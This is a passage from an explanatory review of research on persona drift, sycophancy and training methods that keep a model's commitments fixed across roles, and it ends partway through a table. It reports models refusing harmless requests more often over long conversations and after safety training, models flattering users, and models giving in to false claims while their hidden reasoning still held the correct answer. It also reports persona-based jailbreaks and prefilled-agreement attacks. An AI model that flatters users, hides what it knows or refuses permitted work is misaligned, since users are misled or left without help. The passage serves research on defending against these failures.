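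None of the four ability tests asked the model to play a role that the user wanted. The only evidence on such role-play comes from the insider-trading conversation, where the capped Qwen still took on the role of the broker but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. A developer would want this result, but it is a single case, and nobody scored how well the model played the role. Capping could make roles safer but also harder to play. A floor at the default's typical level forces a pirate to be as assistant-like on this axis as the ordinary tutor, and steering in the same direction had already made models more resistant to new identities.

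### Assigned roles fade towards the default

A model that starts in a role tends to drift the other way. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) gave seven models system prompts to play one of eight fictional characters, including Gaston, the vampire Lestat and HAL 9000, and kept each conversation going for more than 100 rounds. They tested two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, along with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

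Some conversations were interviews about the character's life and tastes, while others were practical requests from real chatbot users, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. The researchers cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from start to end, and added the same test questions at each point. They also ran the procedure with no character to see how the default persona would answer.

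The models gradually lost the character's knowledge and style, and broke character more often. This happened faster when users made practical requests. On a personality questionnaire, the models' answers moved away from the character's known traits and towards those of the default persona. The researchers also searched for words and phrases that distinguished each character from the default, such as "magnificent" for Gaston, and found 41.27% fewer of them by the end of the conversations. The models had gone back to sounding like ordinary assistants rather than becoming erratic.

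Models mostly became safer as they drifted out of character. At the start, models playing a character answered more harmful requests than models without one, but by the end they refused nearly as many. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, at first answered a question about how to hurt someone as much as possible, but refused outright after 102 rounds.

The models also became more likely to refuse harmless questions as the interviews went on. Gemma, playing the witch Mary Sibley, was willing at first to discuss how to stage a massacre for a television show, but declined after 102 rounds. A return to the default persona doesn't fully explain this, because at the start, models without a character refused fewer harmless questions than models playing one.

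Larger models stayed in character better, although even the largest lost some of the role. Every conversation fit well within the model's context window, so running out of context does not explain the loss. The user's messages came from a fixed list in shuffled order, so the user never reacted to what the model said, for example by complaining that Gaston had stopped boasting or by becoming more upset. These conversations therefore lacked the feedback that may drive drift in Lu and colleagues' conversations.

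Fading could spoil a tutoring company's product without endangering anyone. Luz de Araujo and colleagues give the example of a Socratic tutor, which should ask questions and let pupils find the answer. If it slips back into the default persona, it may start giving correct answers, so that pupils learn less.

### How both movements can occur

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the models started in different places. Lu and colleagues' models began at the default persona, so any large movement had to be away from it. Luz de Araujo and colleagues' models began as vampires and villains, far from the default, and could move a long way back towards it. Practical requests favoured the default persona in both experiments, keeping Lu and colleagues' models close to it and making the assigned characters fade faster.

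The instructions for a role also seem to lose influence as a conversation continues. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes research in which models strayed from their instructions within as few as eight rounds. One proposed cause is that the system prompt makes up a shrinking share of the text the model processes, so it loses influence and habits from post-training take over. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) similarly argues that, without a human partner, a model's character converges on whatever training reinforced most.

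What the user talks about must matter as well as the fading of the prompt, because practical requests weakened the characters more than interviews did, even after Luz de Araujo and colleagues accounted for the amount of text. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) suggests how the two causes fit together. It finds that a persona in the system prompt is anchored particularly robustly, and that once the persona is no longer there, the model's identity depends on what happens next in the conversation. Lu and colleagues' models had no system prompt, which left only their training and the user's latest messages to shape their identity.

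On this account, the direction of drift depends on the user. If a pupil asks the pirate tutor for help with a hundred fractions, the accent will probably fade and the tutor will become more like its default. If the pupil talks about panic and loneliness, the accent may also fade, but the tutor could become an uncritical confidant, unlike both the pirate and the default. No experiment has followed the same assigned role through both kinds of conversation.

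Companion apps come closest, since they give a model a character and attract users who confide in it. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) compared such apps with general-purpose models in conversations about suicidal crises. In every condition, the apps produced 1.6 to 4.8 times as many warning signs of harm as the general-purpose models. They were also worse at recognizing a crisis, and often responded harmfully even when they recognized one. But the apps may use different models, instructions and safety filters, so the comparison can't show how much of the harm comes from having a character.

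The choice of model makes a large difference. In *CompanionSafe*, where every model played companion characters under the same kind of pressure, GPT-4o mini behaved unsafely in 46% of dialogues with the most effective simulated user. The much newer GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 7%. A model can evidently stay in a companion role through a difficult conversation without behaving unsafely, at least in a test of this length.

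Some changes may take weeks to appear. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) found that GPT-4.1's responses in companion conversations shifted over four weeks and that it probed less into what users told it. Users brought up a stable mix of situations, and the shift remained when the researchers held that mix at its first-week level. Users may still have confided more deeply in ways the study couldn't measure, but if they didn't, their latest messages alone don't fully explain the shift.

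## Sycophancy and taking on the role the user wants

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, and it can be limited to a single answer. In sycophantic role adoption, the model changes its character because the user would like it to, although nobody has asked it to play a role. For example, a model tutoring a lonely pupil might become a friend who always agrees because the pupil would prefer one.

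Suppose a pupil is comparing fractions. The tutor's behaviour can be judged only by looking at both what the pupil asked for and what the pupil believes:

| | Pupil rightly thinks 1/3 is larger than 1/4 | Pupil wrongly thinks 1/4 is larger than 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Pupil says "Be my biggest fan today"** | The tutor cheers and confirms the answer, as the role requires | A good tutor cheers the effort and corrects the mistake. If it confirms the mistake, it has given up its honesty for the role |
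| **Pupil asks for no role but seems to want praise** | The tutor turns into a fan and confirms the answer. The maths is right, but the tutor has adopted a role to please the pupil | The tutor turns into a fan and confirms the mistake |

Most sycophancy tests count how often a model agrees with a false claim. They would miss a model that stops acting as a tutor and starts acting as a fan when the pupil is right, so there is much better evidence about changes in a model's answers than about changes in its character. Natangelo (2025) argues in *The Narrative Continuity Test* that both changes have the same cause. On this view, a model that softens its position on vaccines and a model that abandons its role are both adapting to what the user seems to want at that moment. The argument is conceptual, and the experiments below test only parts of it.

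### How approval becomes part of the default

Developers train chat models partly on human preferences. People compare two answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and further training makes the chat model's answers score higher. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites research by Sharma and colleagues in which people preferred sycophantic answers to correct ones a significant share of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces the next steps, from biased comparisons to a biased reward and then to a model that agrees more often. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

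A small bias can have a large effect. Suppose people choose the answer that agrees with a user's mistake 60% of the time and the one that corrects it 40% of the time. A standard reward model would then score the agreeing answer higher by log(60/40), or about 0.41. In the idealized theory, training multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by:

e^(difference in reward / β)

As before, β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is 0.2, the odds of agreeing with a mistake rise by a factor of about 7.6, so a model that agreed with 20% of mistakes before training would agree with about 65% afterwards.

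*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that more comparisons can't solve this, because each one records which answer people preferred but not why. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* does propose a solution, a change to training that prevents agreement from increasing and otherwise keeps the model as close as possible to what the usual training would produce. But a developer would have to recognize agreement as a problem before correcting for it.

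If a developer doesn't correct for agreeableness, it becomes part of the default persona, and making that persona more stable would preserve the flaw. The flaw can also spread to other roles. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to be sycophantic only under the default prompt, the models became sycophantic in other roles too.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o meant to improve ChatGPT's default personality. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI explains that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. The company finished the release on a Friday. By Sunday it had changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

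OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't report removing the changes one at a time to test their effects.

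Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' reaction and released the model. The user trial had the same weakness as the new reward because both depended on what users liked.

An update made GPT-4o sycophantic by changing its default persona, so the sycophancy appeared even without a role prompt or a long conversation. OpenAI has since said it will treat personality problems as a reason to block a release.

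### Training a model to be warm

A company that runs an AI tutor might want it to sound kinder without changing what it teaches. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether this is possible. They collected 3,667 replies from real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: two sizes of Llama, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o.

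An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the rewriting instructions. GPT-4o had to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend" and keep every factual detail, so the training targeted only the style of the replies.

The researchers tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The original models gave wrong answers 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by between 4.9 percentage points on trivia and 8.6 points on medicine. The increase was larger when users expressed sadness or a false belief:

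| What the user's message contained | Increase in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Question alone | about 7 points |
| Question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| Question and a false belief | 11 points |
| Question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Sycophancy explains only part of this. The warm models' error rates were about 7 points higher even when the user had expressed no opinion, so extra agreement with false beliefs can account for only about 4 of the 11 points. For example, one user asked whether store-bought vegetarian food commonly contains hidden meat. The warm version of the larger Llama model praised the question and said that many such products can contain meat, although the user had not suggested this.

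The errors could have come from fine-tuning in general, so the researchers also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the replies. These models did about as well as the originals or better. The comparison also makes it less likely that GPT-4o introduced errors while making the replies warmer. According to the earlier version, the researchers made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so any such errors would probably have remained in the cold replies.

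Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length barely changed the result. Scores on tests of general knowledge and school maths stayed about the same, except that the smaller Llama model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. A company relying on these tests would probably conclude that its kinder tutor was as reliable as before.

Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish this training from role-play, because the warm models still present themselves as AI assistants. When the researchers instead used a system prompt to ask the original models to be warm, accuracy fell by less, and less consistently. A warm default may therefore be riskier than a warm role, though the smaller drop may only mean that the prompted models were less warm.

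### Warmth and harmful requests

Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models refused openly harmful requests about as often as the originals. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training can also weaken refusals, and tests whether including less agreeable people in the training data would prevent this. In psychology, people low in agreeableness tend to be blunt, sceptical and resistant to social pressure.

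In the researchers' data, the user is disagreeable and the assistant stays kind. For example, a pupil might snap that an explanation is useless, and the tutor would respond calmly and warmly without simply giving in. Warmth and compliance occur together in most friendly conversations, so a model may learn them as a single habit. The researchers hoped that conversations with difficult users would teach the model to separate the two.

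They first fine-tuned four small models on existing collections of conversations. The table shows how often each model answered 300 harmful requests.

| Training conversations | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 59.7% | 36.7% | 94.3% |
| General empathy | 75.0% | 88.3% | 59.0% | 89.7% |
| Emotional support | 55.3% | 44.3% | 41.0% | 84.7% |
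| Users low in agreeableness | 36.0% | 43.3% | 34.3% | 51.3% |

These collections differ in more than agreeableness, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which every version came from the same ChatGPT conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues' method, which makes only the replies warmer, raised the rate of harmful answers to these requests in just two of the four models, so warmth training doesn't always weaken refusals.

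Making only the users less agreeable restored much of the models' safety, but they gained little or no warmth. When Cheung and Yang also rewrote the replies to be warm and calming, all four models became both warmer and safer than before fine-tuning. The advantage over ordinary warmth training is less certain, because after correction for multiple comparisons, the difference on the 300 requests was statistically significant only in Llama, which had answered nearly all of them to begin with.

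The scoring may also have counted some warmly worded refusals as harmful, because a program marked an answer as harmful unless it contained one of about 30 stock refusal phrases, such as "I cannot". The evidence from inside the models doesn't clearly support the explanation either, because ordinary warmth training also made the directions for warmth and compliance less similar in all four models, including those that became less safe.

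Different training settings may explain why the two studies disagree about refusals. For the open models, Cheung and Yang used a learning rate (how much each example changes the model) 20 times as high as Ibrahim and colleagues did, and trained for up to five passes through the data instead of two. They also used smaller models and different harmful requests. A developer can't assume that a kinder model will refuse less often, and needs to test refusals again after the training.

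### Repeating a false claim

Users can also push a model towards agreement during a conversation. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study by Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona. The researchers gave seven models 100 false statements, such as "Cheese is green", and repeated each one 50 times in the same conversation. ChatGPT 3.5 affirmed three of the statements at first and 18 by the last repetition. Across all 50 repetitions, it affirmed false statements in 12.3% of its answers, compared with 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

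Sometimes the models switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same statement, which doesn't look like settling into a new character that shares the user's beliefs. The researchers also showed models their own false answers in a fresh conversation. Four models corrected all of their errors, which suggests that pressure in the original conversation had caused them. But ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026) notes that there were few errors to correct and that Claude corrected none of its four.

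The models in the Arizona study are old, and repeating a sentence is a weak way to argue. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play a stubborn user who believed something false and offered a new argument at every turn. The table shows how often newer models eventually stated the false belief as fact.

| Model | False fact, within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
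|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 20% |

These rates don't mean that newer models are worse, because Rodriguez and colleagues counted individual answers, whereas Tang and colleagues counted a whole conversation as a failure once the model had given in. The rates for false facts also include the 2% to 8% of questions on which a model failed to state the correct position in its first answer. Claude Sonnet 5 was both a tested model and the judge, so its results may be biased.

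Some of the models wrote out their reasoning before they answered. In 50% to 89% of the failures that Tang and colleagues analysed, this reasoning still contained the correct position. DeepSeek, for example, agreed with a user that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors. Its reasoning included a description of this claim as a lie and a plan to correct it, but the reply left the correction out.

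Longer pressure doesn't always make models more sycophantic. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), two of five models showed less sycophantic reasoning over several turns than in a single one, and for Grok 4.2 the rate fell from 37% to 11%. Many models give in immediately. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, describes a report by UNESCO and University College London in which 15 models abandoned a significant share of their correct answers about the climate, mostly at the first objection.

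A model that changes its answer is not necessarily being sycophantic, since the user may have made a valid point. *FIGS* (2026) criticizes an earlier test that rewarded models only for holding their position, because it never gave them a good reason to change. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) found that under pressure on arithmetic problems, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work.

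### A lapse from the default or part of it?

If sycophancy is a failure to hold the default persona, a firmer default should reduce it. Lu and colleagues' case studies support this view, since activation capping improved Qwen's and Llama's replies to vulnerable users. *SPINE*'s results also fit, because most of the models began with the correct position and lost it under pressure.

The GPT-4o update and the warmth experiments support the view that sycophancy is an expression of the default persona rather than a departure from it. In both, developers or researchers had trained the model to be more agreeable, and it gave worse answers without leaving its ordinary persona. Danilov and colleagues' results also support this view, since the feature that makes Gemma validate users' emotions was active in nearly all of its default answers. A model that gives in at the first objection has also had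 little time to drift from its default persona.

However, a default persona may contain several separate habits of giving in to users rather than a single agreeable trait. If a single trait were responsible, the models that yield most to a user's opinion should also yield most when a user disputes their answer. Huang and Zhang tested ten leading models on moral questions and found almost no relationship between the two, with an average rank correlation of −0.01. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly questioned its answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more affected by the questioning (22 points) than by the opinion (13 points).

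How sycophantic a model is can also depend on the role it plays. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found that more agreeable characters were more sycophantic in nine of 13 fairly small models. For those models, playing a gruff character might be safer than staying close to a very friendly default. But the smallest Qwen model was sycophantic every time, whichever character it played, so changing the role doesn't always remove sycophancy.

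Agreement with false claims in short conversations looks mostly like an expression of the default persona. The slow change into an uncritical confidant is a departure from that persona, though an agreeable default probably makes the change easier. Measuring a model's position on the Assistant Axis when it gives in to the user would help to tell the two apart. The distinction matters to a developer who wants to stabilize a persona, because capping might have stopped Qwen from drifting, but it would have kept the April 2025 version of GPT-4o close to a default that flattered its users.

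## Training methods that keep commitments fixed while the role changes

A company whose AI tutor plays a pirate wants the model to change its accent but still refuse the same requests. Developers can train for this in two broad ways. They can train a single identity so strongly that a role prompt can't displace it, or vary the role during training and teach the same commitments in every role.

Persona-based attacks work by moving a model away from its default persona. Lu and colleagues' models very rarely gave harmful answers while they stayed near the default, so anchoring a model there should make it harder to misuse. But that protection may last only while the model stays near the default. If it learned honesty as part of one character, it could lose that honesty when the character changes. A firmly anchored assistant may also be worse at playing other characters, such as a pirate.

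Varying the role during training deals with this problem more directly. A model trained to refuse the same request while playing a pirate, a queen and a detective is unlikely to associate refusing with any one of them. PerMix-RLVR used the same idea to keep maths answers correct under different personas. However, a developer can train on only so many roles and has to decide beforehand which commitments to teach in all of them. The training could also make the model refuse too much, or make its roles sound alike.

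### What developers choose to hold fixed

Some developers have written down what a role may change. Under Claude's constitution, for example, Claude can take on a pirate tutor's name and accent but can't deny being an AI to a pupil who sincerely wants to know.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ranks principles on three levels. Beam is the company's first open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it.

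| Level | Principles | What a prompt can do |
|---|---|---|
| Invariants | Safety, and the model's core identity as an AI assistant | Nothing: no system, developer or user message may override them |
| Commitments | Accuracy and following instructions | Interact with them, though the model should always try to uphold them |
| Defaults | Helpfulness, including the quality and style of replies | Replace them with other instructions |

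This order puts identity above accuracy. Beam has an absolute rule against letting a prompt change what it fundamentally is, and a strong but lower-ranking rule against stating falsehoods. The tutoring company might well prefer the reverse, since it does a pupil little harm if the pirate never mentions being an assistant, but more if it teaches fractions wrongly.

A model can keep its core identity as an AI assistant while speaking as a pirate, much as an actor stays the same person on stage. How training to keep that identity fixed affects role-play depends on how broadly the training applies the rule, particularly whether it treats a request for a new voice as an attempt to change the identity.

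### Beam's identity training

Reflection justifies the rule with the persona selection model and the finding that distance from the assistant persona predicts misaligned behaviour. Its engineers trained two versions of the model, one for reasoning and tool use and the other for safety, accuracy and conversation. They did the identity training on the second version, in two steps.

The engineers first fine-tuned the model on handwritten and synthetic examples about its identity. Half used Beam's own system prompt and half used a generic one, so that the identity would not depend on a single prompt. They then applied reinforcement learning, using realistic questions about what the model is and adversarial ones meant to alter its identity. A judge model scored the answers, because a simple search for the name would miss nuances and negations such as "I am not Beam."

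The identity examples made up 0.48% of the fine-tuning conversations and 0.01% of the text. A small amount can matter because reinforcement learning has to start from behaviour the model already shows. Reflection describes the process with an equation borrowed from population genetics:

rate of change in log-odds ≈ 2 × c × g × π × (1 − π)

Here π is the share of answers that show the behaviour, g is how much more reward those answers get than the alternatives, and c is a constant for the training recipe. For the same g, a behaviour present in half of the answers grows about 25 times as fast on this scale as one present in 1% of them, and a behaviour that never appears doesn't grow at all. Across 318 training runs, the reward gains predicted by a related equation had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains.

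Finally, the engineers merged the two versions into one model. The merged model wrote its own answers, and training moved its word choices towards those of whichever version was assigned to the task. On identity and safety tasks, that was always the conversational version.

The finished model, Beam, is fairly cautious. In Reflection's safety tests, it refused or safely redirected 88.9% of harmful requests. It answered 81.5% of harmless requests on the same sensitive subjects, but only 70.8% of permissible requests in a grey area. Ordinary users would rarely notice this caution, since Beam refused 2.3% of 100,000 sampled everyday prompts and redirected another 1.1%.

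These results provide little evidence about the effect of identity training alone. Beam also had separate safety training, with its own reward and its own examples of jailbreaks and harmless requests, which probably accounts for most of the refusals. Measuring the effect of identity training would require a second Beam trained the same way but without the identity tasks.

The tests show that a model can still violate a principle described as an invariant. Beam made none of the unsafe tool calls in a set of fixed scenarios, but when a simulated malicious user kept pressing it over several turns, it complied with the harmful aim in 14.5% of cases. Hostile instructions in the developer's prompt also seemed to weaken its refusals more than giving it a search tool did.

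Reflection also checked for "split-braining", in which a merged model behaves like one of its two sources on some prompts and like the other on others. The engineers hid hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts and found no significant loss of reasoning ability. However, models sometimes did not respond to small changes to these prompts, such as a different output format, and showed the conversational version's habits only when given stronger cues.

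### Introducing the persona during pre-training

Beam's identity is introduced after the model has learned to imitate many other speakers. Minder and colleagues tried to establish the assistant's character much earlier, during pre-training, with Synthetic Persona Pretraining. They wrote a constitution and had a language model annotate about 10% of the pre-training documents with first-person comments from a character who holds the constitution's values. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half was benign, so that the character didn't appear only alongside harmful text.

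Each comment came partway through a document, after a special marker that later introduced the assistant's turn in chat. The model therefore learned to predict both the original text and this character's reaction to it. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training text. The other speakers stayed in the data, so the model could still learn to imitate them.

The researchers trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. The pre-training data had no comments for one version, comments throughout for another, and comments only in the final stage for a third. The researchers then gave every version the same post-training, using answers written in the new character's voice.

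When the comments ran throughout pre-training, the model followed its constitution better and made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas that its training had not covered. In one dilemma, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must decide whether to report them. On such dilemmas, the version with early comments did 19 percentage points better than the version with late ones. At a smaller scale, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the gap was only about 4 points. Early comments also changed the model's highest-ranked values from learning and creativity to truthfulness and justice.

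For refusals, however, late comments protected the model at least as well as early ones in tests with eight kinds of attack, including harmful requests wrapped in role-play. A developer who cares only about jailbreaks may therefore gain little from starting early.

The persona also has to survive post-training. Minder and colleagues use "persona binding" for the step in which post-training attaches the assistant to the character from pre-training. Most of the benefit in the moral dilemmas disappeared when they used ordinary chat answers instead of answers in the character's voice. When the binding worked, some values carried over without any reminder. After the researchers removed every post-training example that cited certain articles of the constitution, the early version still cited those articles at 21% of its usual rate, while the model without comments never cited them.

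The models' values held up better than their refusals. Replacing the marker before the assistant's turn made every version easier to jailbreak but barely changed its values. Further training on 60,000 chemistry lessons also weakened refusals, raising the success rate of one set of direct harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%. The chemistry lessons weakened the models' values too, although the early versions kept their lead.

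These tests don't show how a deeply trained persona behaves when a user asks the model to play a pirate. A role prompt normally leaves the assistant's marker in place, so it disturbs the model differently from these tests. The researchers also didn't score how well the models played other characters. They measured values by comparing the probabilities of given options, because models of this size often hedged or refused when they wrote freely.

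### Fine-tuning on a safe role

Most companies lack the resources to pre-train a model again. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) propose a cheaper way to anchor a character. For a small model, it takes a few minutes of fine-tuning. They had Qwen3-Max write a description of a fictional person who is honest, kind, polite and competent at almost any task, then answer questions as that person. They fine-tuned other models on the answers without showing them the description.

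Most of the questions came from personality tests and a survey of people's values. Pang and colleagues explain this choice with Bayes' rule, which Marks and colleagues also use in the persona selection model. A model learns about a role from an answer only if other roles would have answered differently. Suppose the safe character and a swindler are equally likely at first, and the question is whether to return a lost wallet. If the safe character says yes 90% of the time and the swindler 10%, a yes raises the probability of the safe character from 50% to 90%. A question about the capital of France would leave that probability at 50%, because both would give the same answer.

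The researchers rewrote the questionnaire items as everyday situations, such as being invited to a new neighbour's home, so that the model would learn the character and not the questionnaire format. They added 240 harmful questions, with refusals in the character's own words. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model on the same harmful questions with standard refusals, and on ordinary chat in place of the character's answers.

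The first figure in each table cell is the share of attacks that produced a harmful answer, averaged over five sets of tests. The second is for a harder test on three of those sets, in which the researchers started the model's reply with words of agreement.

| Model | Before | Standard refusals | Safe role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, base | 73.6% / 75.9% | 7.7% / 65.1% | 1.8% / 23.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B, base | 65.8% / 70.4% | 15.3% / 42.6% | 8.7% / 16.5% |
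| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 55.6% / 59.6% | 14.1% / 41.3% | 14.4% / 19.6% |
| LRC-4B, base | 37.2% / 24.7% | 22.2% / 12.7% | 18.8% / 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, post-trained | 24.1% / 22.5% | 20.6% / 17.2% | 21.9% / 28.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, post-trained | 7.5% / 2.0% | 0.9% / 6.7% | 3.5% / 1.9% |

The second figures for the base models are more impressive. Standard refusals are often just a habit of starting with "I cannot", which stops working once someone else has written the start of the answer. The safe character held up better, presumably because its values also influence the rest of the answer.

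Safe-role training also reduced needless refusals. The Llama model fully answered 54% of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests after learning the safe role, compared with 30% after learning standard refusals. It still did not fully answer the other 46%, which is a lot for a product.

The method did much less for the models in the last two rows, which already had a default persona. The post-trained Qwen2.5-3B even became easier to attack in the harder test than it had been before any extra training. Pang and colleagues suggest that training has to change an existing character in these models, which is harder than establishing one from scratch. As evidence, they note that the post-trained Qwen2.5-3B needed much larger adjustments during training than its base version.

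Personality test results also suggest that one established persona can make another harder to train, even when both are polite and honest. The researchers measured how evenly a model spread its answers across the five options, with 0 meaning that it always chose the same one. Safe-role training lowered this figure from 1.13 to 0.65 in the Llama base model but raised it from 0.20 to 0.91 in the post-trained Qwen3-4B. The new character seems to have made an already clear default less consistent. This evidence comes from only two post-trained models, though, and these had less room to become safer.

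Fine-tuning protected LRC-4B against attacks better than a system prompt describing the character did. Attacks succeeded 33.0% of the time with the system prompt and 18.8% after fine-tuning. But the fine-tuned model still gave harmful answers to 48.4% of a set of attacks that included role-play instructions, so a safe default persona offered only partial protection when a prompt told the model to play someone else.

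### Training against changing personas

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, train on the change of role itself. Their starting point is that a model's decision about a harmful request should depend on the request and not on the character it is playing:

P(safe answer | persona, request) ≈ P(safe answer | request)

The rule applies to every persona and every harmful request, but the persona can still affect style. A pirate and a librarian can use different words to refuse to explain bomb-making, but they should refuse equally often.

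The training alternates between an attacker and a defender. The attacker searches for persona descriptions that make the current model less likely to refuse. It starts from a pool of 35 characters, uses another language model to vary and combine them, and tracks which lineages produce effective personas. The defender then trains the model on the personas the attacker found, and the cycle repeats with the improved model.

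The defender's training combines three goals:

total loss = preference loss + α × ordinary fine-tuning loss + λ × consistency penalty

The preference loss trains the model to favour a safe answer over a harmful one under each persona. The fine-tuning loss uses everyday tasks and harmless requests to keep the model useful. The consistency penalty compares the model's answers to the same harmful request with and without a persona, using the answers without a persona as the standard to match. The weights α and λ balance the three terms.

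The penalty is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose a model refuses a request 98% of the time with no persona. If it refuses 95% of the time as a pirate and 40% of the time as a villain, the penalties, counting only whether it refuses, are:

pirate: 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.95) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.05) ≈ 0.01

villain: 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.40) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.60) ≈ 0.81

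Training therefore puts far more pressure on the villain persona. Li and colleagues take the idea for the penalty from information theory, where a similar quantity sets an upper limit on how much the answer can depend on the persona. In training, they swap the two sets of probabilities so that the model learns the full range of safe answers instead of settling on one stock reply. The mathematical limit doesn't hold for the swapped version, so the theory motivates the penalty but doesn't guarantee that it works.

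The researchers tested the method on personas that did not appear in training. These personas were based on personality types and had been developed against a different model, using a different search method. The table shows the average rate of harmful answers across seven sets of requests.

| Model | Original | Trained without the consistency penalty | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1% | 9.9% | 5.4% |
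| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2% | 7.2% | 5.2% |

This is a large improvement. These personas were designed to defeat refusals, so an ordinary persona, such as a pirate, would probably be an easier test. Training without the consistency penalty achieved about 92% of the improvement in each model. Most of the improvement seems to come from practice at refusing under many personas, together with ordinary safety examples. A developer who finds the penalty hard to implement could still get most of the benefit without it.

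The models became more cautious. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 5.4% to 9.1% in Qwen and from 12.8% to 17.9% in Llama. General ability stayed about the same in Llama and fell by about 2 points in Qwen, mostly because of one science test.

Making roles safer did not make them much harder to play, at least in Qwen and Llama. On a standard test, the score for staying consistent with a character fell from 2.83 to 2.82 in Qwen and from 2.69 to 2.63 in Llama. There was also very little change in the scores for conversation and for how engaging the character was.

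However, the role-play scores don't separate villains from other characters, and safety training usually harms the portrayal of villains most. The penalty compares whole answers, and the answer without a persona is in the assistant's usual voice. This could also train the model to drop the pirate's accent whenever it declines a request, which a test of ordinary role-play would miss.

The method also keeps behavior consistent only for the kinds of requests the developer includes in training. Its penalty applies to harmful requests, so it keeps refusals consistent. When playing a pirate, a model trained this way might refuse to help with a bomb and still agree with a pupil who thinks 1/4 is larger than 1/3. To extend the method to honesty, the developer would have to train on conversations with mistaken users and have the model match a better standard than the default persona, which already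 flatters people.

### Removing one persona

*LLM Persona Unlearning* describes PACE, a method for developers who know exactly which persona they don't want. PACE is meant to make that persona hard to bring out while keeping a useful one that answers the same questions, such as a supportive but honest persona in place of a sycophantic one. Unlearning changes the model itself, whereas activation capping limits the model's behaviour while it runs, and someone who downloads an open model can switch such controls off.

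The researchers had each model answer the same questions as both characters and used 400 pairs of answers to find a direction in its activations that separates the two. Training then changes the model's activations just before it starts to answer a prompt that asks for the unwanted character. One part of the loss moves them away from that character:

erasure loss = max(0, unwanted position − counterpart position + margin)

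If the sycophant's position is 5, the honest character's is 1 and the margin is 1, the first part of the loss is 5. It reaches zero once the sycophant's position falls to 0, so it doesn't push the position any lower. The second part of the loss keeps the rest of the activations similar to the honest character's. Without it, the model could avoid sycophancy by producing nonsense, as happened with some older unlearning methods.

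The next table shows the results for sycophancy, with the scores before and after in each cell. A removal score of 100 means that the model shows no sycophancy even when prompted to be sycophantic. The wording of these prompts was new to the model.

| Model | Removal of sycophancy | Honest counterpart | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6 → 100.0 | 71.9 → 71.1 | 68.7 → 65.8 |
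| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.5 → 79.6 | 81.0 → 81.8 | 68.7 → 68.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.2 → 77.9 | 80.7 → 80.0 | 74.0 → 71.6 |

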